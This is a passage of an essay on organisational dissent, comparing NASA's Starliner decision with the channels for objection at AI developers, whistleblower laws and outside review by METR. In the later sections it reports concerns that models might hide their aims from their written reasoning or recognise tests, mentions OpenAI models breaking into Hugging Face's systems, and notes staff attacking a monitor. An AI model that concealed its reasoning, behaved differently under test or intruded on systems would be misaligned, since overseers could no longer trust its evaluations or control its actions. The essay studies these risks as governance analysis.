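The joint memo guards against what happened with Columbia, when a manager didn't know who was asking or why. The right of appeal lets the dissenter take a concern past a manager who blocks it. Both help only after someone has raised a concern. Under the rules, dissenters should also be competent on the subject and raise the matter professionally and in good time. This discourages contrarians, but it may also discourage an engineer who merely finds a test result odd. Because Formal Dissent means disagreeing with a decision or action, it is hard to use while a decision is still being made.

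### The Starliner decision

NASA faced its most serious test of these reforms in 2024. In 2014, it had hired Boeing and SpaceX to build separate spacecraft to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA wanted one available if the other was delayed or grounded (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, 2026).

Boeing's Starliner spacecraft launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time it couldn't move forward to dock. Controllers and crew recovered four of the thrusters and completed the docking. NASA then had to decide whether the two astronauts should come home in Starliner or wait several months for a SpaceX capsule.

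Boeing said publicly that Starliner could bring its crew back safely. SpaceNews reported that engineers repeated the firings on a similar thruster on the ground. A Teflon seal swelled in the heat and restricted the flow of propellant, but the engineers couldn't predict how much use the thrusters could take before they failed. On 24 August, NASA announced that Starliner would return empty. An official said NASA's representatives at the final review were unanimous.

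NASA's leaders often talked about dissent that summer. The head of its safety office said he was "hyper-focused" on organizational silence, when employees can't or won't speak up about problems. SpacePolicyOnline quoted Bill Nelson, the Administrator at the time, as saying that NASA had encouraged all its employees to come forward with objections. Officials responded to rumours of formal dissents by saying that NASA had not yet reached a consensus to dissent from. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) also quotes the programme's manager, who denied that the final discussions had involved yelling and screaming.

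The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group that Congress set up in 1968, had observed the process closely and praised it in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). A month later NASA commissioned an independent investigation, which it published in February 2026. The investigators based the part on organisation and culture on 66 interviews with people ranging from line engineers to senior managers. Their findings differ sharply from the panel's. The Space Review's *We failed them* summarises the findings, and Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, reproduces a long passage on dissent.

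| Subject | Safety panel, January 2025 | Investigators, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical authorities | Had an appropriate voice | Felt that others undervalued or ignored their input |
| Burden of proof | NASA demanded proof that the mission was safe | Some people felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe |
| Senior leaders | Stayed closely engaged | Should have been more active in helping the two sides talk |
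| Range of views | NASA thoroughly considered all relevant perspectives | Overly optimistic presentations discouraged dissenting views |

Joey Roulette of Reuters quotes an official who told the investigators, "There was yelling in meetings." Another said the teams had no clear way to resolve conflicts, although NASA's written dissent process had existed for years.

Timing may explain some of the difference. The investigators found that discussions became more productive later in the mission, after Boeing replaced key people and senior leaders recognised that they should have been more involved. The two groups also had different sources. The panel attended formal reviews and spoke mainly to leaders and prominent groups such as the astronauts, so it was less likely than the investigators to hear from an engineer who had given up arguing.

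The investigators' evidence has weaknesses too. Their witnesses knew that another thruster had failed on the way home, and may have remembered their earlier doubts as firmer than they were. Jared Isaacman, the Administrator who published the findings, had long criticised Boeing and had flown twice with SpaceX. But the investigators finished in November 2025, a month before he took office.

The panel later became more critical. One member said it had been unclear for far too long who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide, Gizmodo reported. The early praise therefore probably missed a real problem. A developer's board could make the same mistake if it judged how freely staff speak by attending review meetings and asking executives. Interviewing junior staff would be a better check.

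### Silence without fear of punishment

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought overt retaliation for raising a safety concern at NASA was extremely unlikely, and had heard of no examples. People working on Starliner still stopped speaking up. One witness recalled others saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Another said that opposing the majority felt like "pushing a rock uphill". The investigators concluded that staff kept quiet because they believed programme leaders had formed a position before hearing everyone's views.

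If the colleagues in the earlier team of ten were friendlier, a member might lose only 5 by speaking up, instead of 20. If she is sure that her information will change the decision, she expects to gain 10, so she speaks. If she thinks it has a one in ten chance of changing the decision, her expected gain is only 1, so she stays silent. Neither anonymity nor a promise not to punish her addresses her doubt that speaking up will change the decision.

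A more promising remedy is for leaders to withhold their own views until their staff have spoken, as Sunstein did in his White House office. The Starliner interviews support this, though they show only what staff believed about their leaders, who may have been open to persuasion. But staff who think their leaders can't be persuaded have the same reason to keep quiet whether or not they are right.

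Some obstacles were more ordinary. Technical teams said they had too little time to study the data before meetings. The mission management team published no agendas, so people felt they had to attend every meeting in case the decision about how to bring the crew home was made there. A developer could avoid both problems by circulating test results early and announcing when it will make the decision.

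### Where the concerns went

The technical authorities felt ignored in the decision about the crew's return, but the concerns eventually got through. The investigators report that "governance intervention" ensured that engineers analysed more data before NASA decided. No similar intervention helped the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia. This is evidence for giving reviewers some formal power over a decision as well as a chance to speak.

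Caution was also easier than in the past because NASA could bring the crew home in a SpaceX capsule, whereas the shuttle programme had no other vehicle. The panel also notes that Starliner had met the objectives that required a crew by the time it docked. It is less clear whether the technical authorities would have prevailed if waiting had meant abandoning the mission. Reviewers at an AI developer who find a safety problem just before a model's release are in a similar position, and they will find it easier to object if the company has prepared a limited release or another fallback.

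The earlier decision to launch the crew went less well. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed orbital flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that heat might push the thrusters beyond their qualified limits. The investigators found that NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving this problem, and so misjudged how serious it was. They blamed a "reluctance to challenge Boeing's interpretations and failure to act on engineering concerns", which suggests that engineers spoke up but managers either did not hear them or were not persuaded. Officials also worried that Boeing might leave the programme.

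But part of the failure was unrelated to dissent. In *Message from Jared Isaacman*, Isaacman (2026) writes that NASA's hands-off management had left the agency without the knowledge to certify the spacecraft confidently. Earlier investigations had often stopped at the immediate cause of a fault or accepted the fault as unexplained.

The schedule probably made this worse. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date for 41 months, about two-thirds of the time. Isaacman writes that more than thirty scheduled launch attempts caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". When a launch always seems close, there is never a good time to begin a long test. A developer that released a new model every few months would put its reviewers in much the same position.

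NASA also failed to start one of its own procedures. Starliner's problems cost one hundred times the $2 million threshold for a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category, yet NASA didn't declare a mishap until 2026. Isaacman says this was partly out of concern for the programme's reputation. At first, the programme investigated itself. SpaceQ reports that the safety panel now wants NASA's rules to require a prompt declaration whenever an anomaly affects the safety of the crew or spacecraft. That seems sensible, because people have a reason not to start a procedure that will embarrass them.

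### Nuclear regulation and intelligence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its staff file a differing professional opinion, and the proposal for a government AGI project discussed earlier uses that channel as one of its models. A written filing makes it harder for a manager to lose a concern before it reaches senior staff. It helps less when employees expect to suffer for filing or think the reviewers have already decided. A company considering a similar channel should therefore ask how many filings changed a decision and how the filers' careers went afterwards.

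After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel created a devil's-advocate unit within its intelligence service. The unit reportedly gave warnings before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. If the reports are accurate, the unit did its job, but either its warnings didn't reach the people who could act on them, or those people read them and disagreed. Better access to senior officials would help only in the first case.

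Officials may also have discounted the unit's 2023 warnings, just as participants in the experiments discounted devil's advocates. Whether they were right to do so depends partly on how often the unit had warned of attacks that never came.

### The false alarms nobody investigates

Roberto, who studied the Columbia accident with two colleagues, sees the same pattern in Starliner: organizational silence, dismissed technical concerns and overly optimistic analysis. He may well be right, but, as with the Bay of Pigs, investigators might find just as many ignored warnings in projects that succeeded.

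Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency makes 1,000 launches, and that managers overrule engineers' objections before 200 of them. Four of those 200 launches end in disaster, as does one of the other 800. Investigators would find that managers had overruled an objection before four of the five disasters. That 80% figure looks damning, but 196 of the 200 launches that went ahead over objections, or 98%, were safe.

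The objections in this example are still informative. A launch has a 2% chance of disaster if engineers object and a 0.125% chance if they don't, so disaster is 16 times as likely when they object. But stopping every launch that drew an objection would prevent four disasters and also stop 196 safe flights. That may be worth it if a disaster is bad enough and a delay does little harm. Accident reports alone can't settle the question, because they cover the five disasters but not the 196 safe flights.

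Starliner is unusual because NASA investigated it even though nobody was hurt. NASA heeded the warnings, and the empty capsule landed safely. In 2024, The Space Review reported that none of the faults on the return flight would have prevented the astronauts from getting home. Investigators later pointed out that the thruster failure in the crew module had left it no backup for control in one direction, and that losing the remaining thruster would have killed anyone on board.

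The engineers who opposed a crewed return therefore warned of a disaster that didn't happen. Their objection was still sound, because nobody in August 2024 could say how long the thrusters would last. A developer that stops a release would likewise have to judge its reviewers' objections by the evidence available when they made them.

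## What developers' rules and the law provide for disagreement

Suppose an evaluator at an AI developer thinks that one of the tests behind a risk assessment was too easy to justify its conclusion. Nobody has broken a rule, and she can't show that the model is dangerous. At NASA, she and her manager could write a joint memo, and she could appeal the decision. At an AI developer, her options depend on the company's policies and a few recent laws. Most of these policies and laws do more for someone who reports misconduct than for someone who simply disagrees.

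### Commenting on Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July. Under it, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether it thinks the models' benefits justify those dangers.

Anthropic's experts draft the report. The company then asks for internal feedback, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, so the evaluator's complaint is the kind of feedback it requests. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who carries out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback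 to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors.

Sending the feedback along with the report is a useful safeguard, because a criticism is passed on even if the final draft ignores it. But nobody has to answer it. NASA's managers had to record a decision on a dissenter's memo, whereas Anthropic's chief executive and RSO can approve a Risk Report without explaining why they rejected an objection to it. The policy also doesn't specify whom Anthropic asks for feedback, or whether the directors see the comments themselves or a summary. A summary could reduce the evaluator's doubt to a remark that some reviewers had questions about methodology.

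The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and RSO have made it. They must approve the report only if marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose, plays a major role in its case for going ahead. An employee who noticed that a report relied on this argument without the approval of the board and the Trust would have found a breach of the rules. However, the RSO makes the judgment calls on interpreting the policy, so would probably decide whether the argument had played a major role.

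The feedback procedure may also come too late. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each release. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy describes the feedback procedure only for Risk Reports. If Anthropic starts using a riskier model internally between reports, it reviews that decision afterwards, in the next report. By the time the evaluator can comment formally, her colleagues may have been using the model for months.

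Dissenters also have fewer fixed rules to appeal to than they once did. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delaying its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If its competitors all have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

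Under the original rule, an employee could object that a required safeguard was missing, and colleagues could check whether it was. Now she may have to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, a judgment an executive can simply disagree with.

Anthropic can still hold back a model when no rule requires it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei could extend the delay if progress by January didn't satisfy him, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The evaluator can only try to persuade a chief executive, who can evidently stop a release on his own judgment.

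### Two hundred readers

Version 3.4 also reduced the number of people who are certain to see a complete Risk Report. Anthropic previously promised to share it with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share it with at least 200 employees and to give the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information may be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.

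Imagine a report with a flaw that one reader in a hundred would notice, and assume that readers notice it independently. The chance that at least one of 200 readers notices is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If each person who notices speaks up only one time in five, the chance that anyone mentions the flaw is much lower:

1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

Anthropic would need about 1,000 readers to make up for that silence. Making it easier to speak up would probably take less work than finding 800 more readers, and it carries less risk of a leak. Neither would help if the report had left out the awkward test result.

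### Reporting a breach of Anthropic's rules

Staff can also report possible breaches of Anthropic's policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose who receives the report from options that include the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't answer to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings, correct any breach it confirms and protect whoever made the report from retaliation. It updates the board on these reports every quarter, whether or not it has substantiated them. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it tells the board promptly.

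The choice of recipient matters because the RSO, who receives complaints that someone has broken the policy, also interprets the policy and approves decisions about models. An evaluator who thought the RSO had approved a model in breach of the policy would have good reason to complain to someone else.

In an earlier analysis of the detailed reporting rules, AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, stresses that they are not a complete whistleblowing policy. They cover suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while Anthropic deals with other misconduct under policies that it had not published at the time. According to AIWI, research partners and outside evaluators also seem to be allowed to use the channel. In a later update log, Anthropic (2026) reports that it has expanded the reporting channels and added a way for employees to ask informally about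 a possible breach.

An informal conversation gives a nervous employee somewhere to start, but it doesn't trigger an investigation. She might leave believing she had reported a problem when, under the rules, she had not.

The rules leave a bigger gap when a decision complies with them. If the evaluator thinks Anthropic took every required step and still reached an unsafe decision, she has no noncompliance to report. She can tell her manager or comment on the next Risk Report, but nobody has to investigate. Sunstein's argument is mostly about this kind of disagreement.

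Anthropic's compliance review doesn't fill this gap. About once a year, the company commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had asked for feedback, but would not consider whether the company should have taken the evaluator's advice.

Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from raising safety concerns publicly. Anyone it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause may still raise such concerns and reveal that the clause exists. The promise covers criticism rather than confidentiality, so a former evaluator could say publicly that she thought a test was inadequate, but the promise alone would not entitle her to publish the results.

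### OpenAI's advisory group and reporting line

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of company leaders, reviews the evidence about a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can accept or reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

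OpenAI employees can request a summary of SAG's recommendations and the test results, so the evaluator could try to find out whether SAG knew about the weakness in her test. Employees can also raise concerns about violations of the framework and about how OpenAI implements it. This is broader than Anthropic's channel for noncompliance, since a company can implement a rule badly without breaking it.

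OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In that breach, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It is also unclear who now does some of the work, because the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes that report (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

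In September, OpenAI rated a model as a critical cybersecurity risk for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model requires stronger safeguards because, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

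If OpenAI made this a firm rule, the evaluator could challenge a written argument during training, before a launch date created pressure to approve the model. But she would need access to the document and a way to object to it. OpenAI says it is building towards full safety cases, and it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on SAG's recommendations, and lists foreseeable conditions in which that justification might no longer hold. If the evaluator persuaded SAG to state that the justification depends on her test having brought out the model's full abilities, her doubt would be recorded with the decision. Later evidence that the test had missed something would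 give OpenAI a clear reason to revisit the decision.

OpenAI's treatment of uncertainty could also help the evaluator. The company reports that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Some people working on Starliner felt they had to prove the spacecraft unsafe. Under OpenAI's approach, the evaluator would need to show only that the test could not rule out the danger. However, OpenAI cites this as an example of past caution and does not promise to do the same every time.

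The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no procedure for an employee who disagrees with SAG, and no rule for passing on differing views among SAG members. It mentions employee warnings only as one way to detect possible safety incidents. A model that gets out of a test environment would probably count as an incident, but a test that was too easy would not.

The evaluator could also use OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI (2026) published in January. Staff can take concerns about AI safety, the law or company policy to a manager, HR, Compliance or Legal. They can also use an anonymous Integrity Line, which OpenAI set up in April 2024. The policy prohibits retaliation.

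Her concern clearly falls within the policy. OpenAI says its Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle potential violations of law or policy and may share certain issues with the board's Audit Committee. Those teams are well suited to investigating misconduct, but the announcement doesn't explain who would judge a technical complaint about a test, or whether the evaluator would get an answer.

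Employees may also report to government agencies, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission and California's Attorney General. Current and former employees may reveal trade secrets only in legally protected disclosures. OpenAI removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreements in 2024, so confidentiality is now the main contractual limit on what former staff can say about safety.

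### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have published less about how their staff can disagree. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, corporate governance bodies decide whether a safety case is adequate. Under Meta's framework, senior leaders make the decision. Both frameworks concentrate on risk thresholds and safeguards rather than on what an employee can do if she thinks the leaders are wrong.

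xAI's 2025 Risk Management Framework refers to whistleblower protection for employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. That could help someone who discovered an attack in preparation, but a doubt about a test is a long way from an imminent threat.

Google and Meta have accepted some outside scrutiny. Both took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in a pilot assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies might operate outside their developers' control. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

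### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from disclosing a danger, and from retaliating against those who do. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

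Because a company can create such a danger without breaking a rule, SB 53 covers some of the disagreements that Anthropic's noncompliance channel leaves out. But the evaluator would have to connect the weak test to a specific danger, and her complaint is that nobody can tell whether one exists.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. To use it, an employee need only believe in good faith that her information indicates such a danger or violation. The company must update her every month on its investigation and response. It must also share disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, although a company can train and release a model in less time.

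The monthly update requirement is a stronger duty to respond than anything in Anthropic's feedback procedure. It might encourage people like the Starliner staff who kept quiet because they thought speaking up would change nothing. But a company could comply with a brief message saying it had investigated and found no cause for concern, which would do little to persuade a sceptical employee to speak up again.

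SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or a software engineer who comes across a worrying result by chance, may not qualify. The law also protects disclosures only to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

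New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower provisions, so workers in New York must rely on section 740 of the state's labour law. That section protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who disclose a practice they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

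Section 740 therefore covers more people than SB 53, but it doesn't require an anonymous channel or monthly updates. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body. This gives the company a chance to fix the problem, but it also identifies the workers to the people they may fear.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to what Sunstein recommends. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has refused to sign.

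Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of such a culture include staff who can challenge decisions about serious risks and risk assessors who are independent enough to be unbiased. Companies can also check whether staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and whether staff actively use the reporting channels and see appropriate action taken on their reports. But a company could do well on all these measures and still not answer the evaluator's objection.

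The code also includes a commitment not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. An evaluator whose objections in a review meeting annoy her manager must rely on the weaker promises about culture. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Like the code's commitment, these rules help someone who reports a breach more than someone who disagrees with a lawful decision.

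None of these laws lets an employee stop a release by objecting to it. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU or order the company to withdraw it. An employee's report could prompt the Commission to look into a model, but the Commission would have to justify any action itself.

### Reviewers from outside the company

Some company leaders want the law to give outsiders a larger role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. He does not list protection for employees who dissent as a separate principle.

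Anthropic's policy already requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. Anthropic asks them to publish any disagreements with its main claims.

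Under the policy, the reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. An objection could therefore be on schedule and still arrive 37 days after the board received the report. By then the chief executive and the RSO will have approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviewers finish before the board and the Trust consider a report, which would make their objections much more useful.

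In October, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with independent evaluators (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees now have access similar to Anthropic staff's, with company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

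A developer's right to redact can keep important evidence out of a published review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it described the important ones in general terms.

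This leaves the public, like the later reviewers in the cascade example, with a verdict but not the evidence behind it. Readers can decide how far to trust METR, but they can't check most of its reasoning. Publishing the verdict is still useful because it shows when outsiders disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

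Embedded assessors like METR's at Anthropic might give the evaluator another way to raise her doubt. If she mentioned the weak test to one of them, the assessor could examine it and publish a finding without naming her. But she would need to know that her company allowed such conversations, since SB 53 does not list outside assessors among the recipients of protected disclosures. The assessor would also need enough time and expertise to follow up. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes article that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

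### Who has to respond

The table compares the main routes for raising a dissenting view. "No stated duty" means that the rules described here don't require a reply, though managers may still choose to give one.

| Route | Who can dissent | Who must receive it | Who must answer | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on an Anthropic Risk Report | Staff whom Anthropic asks for comments | Chief executive and RSO, then the board and the Trust | No stated duty | Chief executive and RSO; the board or the Trust can withhold approval if marginal risk plays a major role |
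| Anthropic noncompliance report | Any staff member, anonymously if preferred | The chosen recipient; the board gets quarterly updates | Anthropic must investigate and document its findings, but has no stated duty to reply | Chief executive and RSO |
| OpenAI safety review | SAG, through its recommendations | OpenAI's leadership | Leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations | Chief executive or a designated person; the board can reverse the decision |
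| OpenAI Raising Concerns Policy | Any employee, anonymously if preferred | Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security, for potential violations | No stated duty | Same as for an OpenAI safety review |
| SB 53 internal channel | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | The company; officers and directors at least quarterly | The company, every month | The law gives nobody this power |
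| New York labour law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and many contractors | The employer, usually before a public body | No stated duty | The law gives nobody this power |
| EU Code of Practice | Workers at companies that have signed the safety chapter | Depends on the company's own channels | No set reply, but appropriate action on reports is a sign of a healthy culture | The company; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act |
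| METR at Anthropic | Six METR employees | Anthropic, which can require redactions | No stated duty | Anthropic, not METR |

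## What has happened when developers' staff disagreed or stayed silent

A company can write good rules for raising objections and still have staff who never use them. To find out what employees of AI developers have done in practice, outsiders rely on reviews the companies publish, staff surveys, incident reports, and people who resign or talk to journalists.

All these sources miss some staff, because a published review contains only objections that someone wrote down and the company agreed to release, and a press report depends on people willing to talk to a reporter. Most of the evidence also concerns Anthropic and OpenAI. Both have published accounts of their own failures, so the number of known failures doesn't show that they are worse run than competitors that disclose less.

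### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic published a practice run of the kind of risk assessment it expected to need for more dangerous models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with two critiques, one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR.

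Both groups of reviewers accepted the risk level but doubted some of the arguments for it. The internal team had the same information as the authors, checked their facts and independently analyzed many of the results. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by one of the report's authors, says that the team disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims without revealing them in its written reasoning, and that it might recognise tests without showing it. Either would weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model was safe because it had behaved well in tests. METR also found that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. The possibility of hidden aims slightly reduced METR's confidence in the risk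 report's conclusion, but METR still agreed with it.

The reviewers clearly changed the text. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version lists 3 and 9. Some of the final issues were new, so at least 11 of the original 23 were gone. Bowman and colleagues write that the exercise also led them to revise their account of how a model might cause harm and supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models. They didn't accept every criticism, and thought that more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements.

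One of the most useful corrections began when METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not taught the model to keep suspicious reasoning out of its written working. Anthropic first replied that any training pressure to do this was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that anyone had hidden this. It seems that nobody had looked closely enough before METR asked, rather than that someone had kept a doubt quiet.

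METR also tried to find out whether staff would contradict their employer. It asked to interview people who had not seen Anthropic's answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack. METR could contact these volunteers and other employees privately, but it had interviewed only one person by the time it published its review. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

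METR then asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic said it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks. This is weak evidence that nobody disagreed, because staff could think the risk report's argument was poor without having any noncompliance to report.

Customers had been using Opus 4 since May, and Anthropic (2025) had already determined that the model fell below the threshold for requiring such a report under its policy. No launch depended on the reviewers' verdict. The exercise shows that Anthropic's staff can criticise their colleagues' reasoning in public, but it doesn't show what happens when the criticism would delay a product.

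### Later reports, and a review by Claude

One of METR's objections came up again five months later, in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Its main disagreement was again about whether the alignment tests could be trusted if the model might recognise them as tests. Anthropic had not resolved this objection to METR's satisfaction, but that doesn't necessarily mean the company ignored it. Researchers may not yet know how to rule the problem out.

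Outsiders can read METR's criticisms of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, but not Anthropic's internal review of that section. Anthropic gave METR the internal review as a nonpublic document, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether employees had raised the same points before METR did.

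Readers can't always tell who prompted a correction. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update*, a risk assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Three days later, it clarified that staff had attacked one key component of a monitoring system rather than the whole system. The document's list of changes doesn't name who spotted the problem. It could have been an employee whose comment came too late for the first version, or a reader outside the company.

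Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft of the company's August 2026 Risk Report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the review took 24 minutes. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address some of them in more detail, but it released the report anyway.

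The review also covered Anthropic's decision to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides. This is rare evidence that a disagreement about a risk rating reached the people who decide, though it is weaker evidence about junior staff.

An AI reviewer can read far more messages than a person can, and it doesn't have to work with the people who wrote them afterwards, but it can't find doubts that nobody wrote down. This reviewer was also assessing the risks of models like itself, a conflict of interest that the review acknowledged in its opening lines.

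Recent cybersecurity incidents prompted the higher rating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. METR had questioned the tests behind those arguments in two earlier reviews. The incidents apparently influenced the rating more than METR's reviews did.

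### Sixteen answers

A survey can reach employees who would never volunteer an objection. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that those tests could no longer show its limits, so the company relied heavily on its staff's judgment.

Anthropic surveyed 16 technical employees and included people who worked on infrastructure and maintenance so that the group would be more representative. It asked them whether the model was more likely than not to become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

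In the first round, five of the 16 chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five by direct message and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR thought it would be more accurate to say that one person had not answered and the other 15 had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

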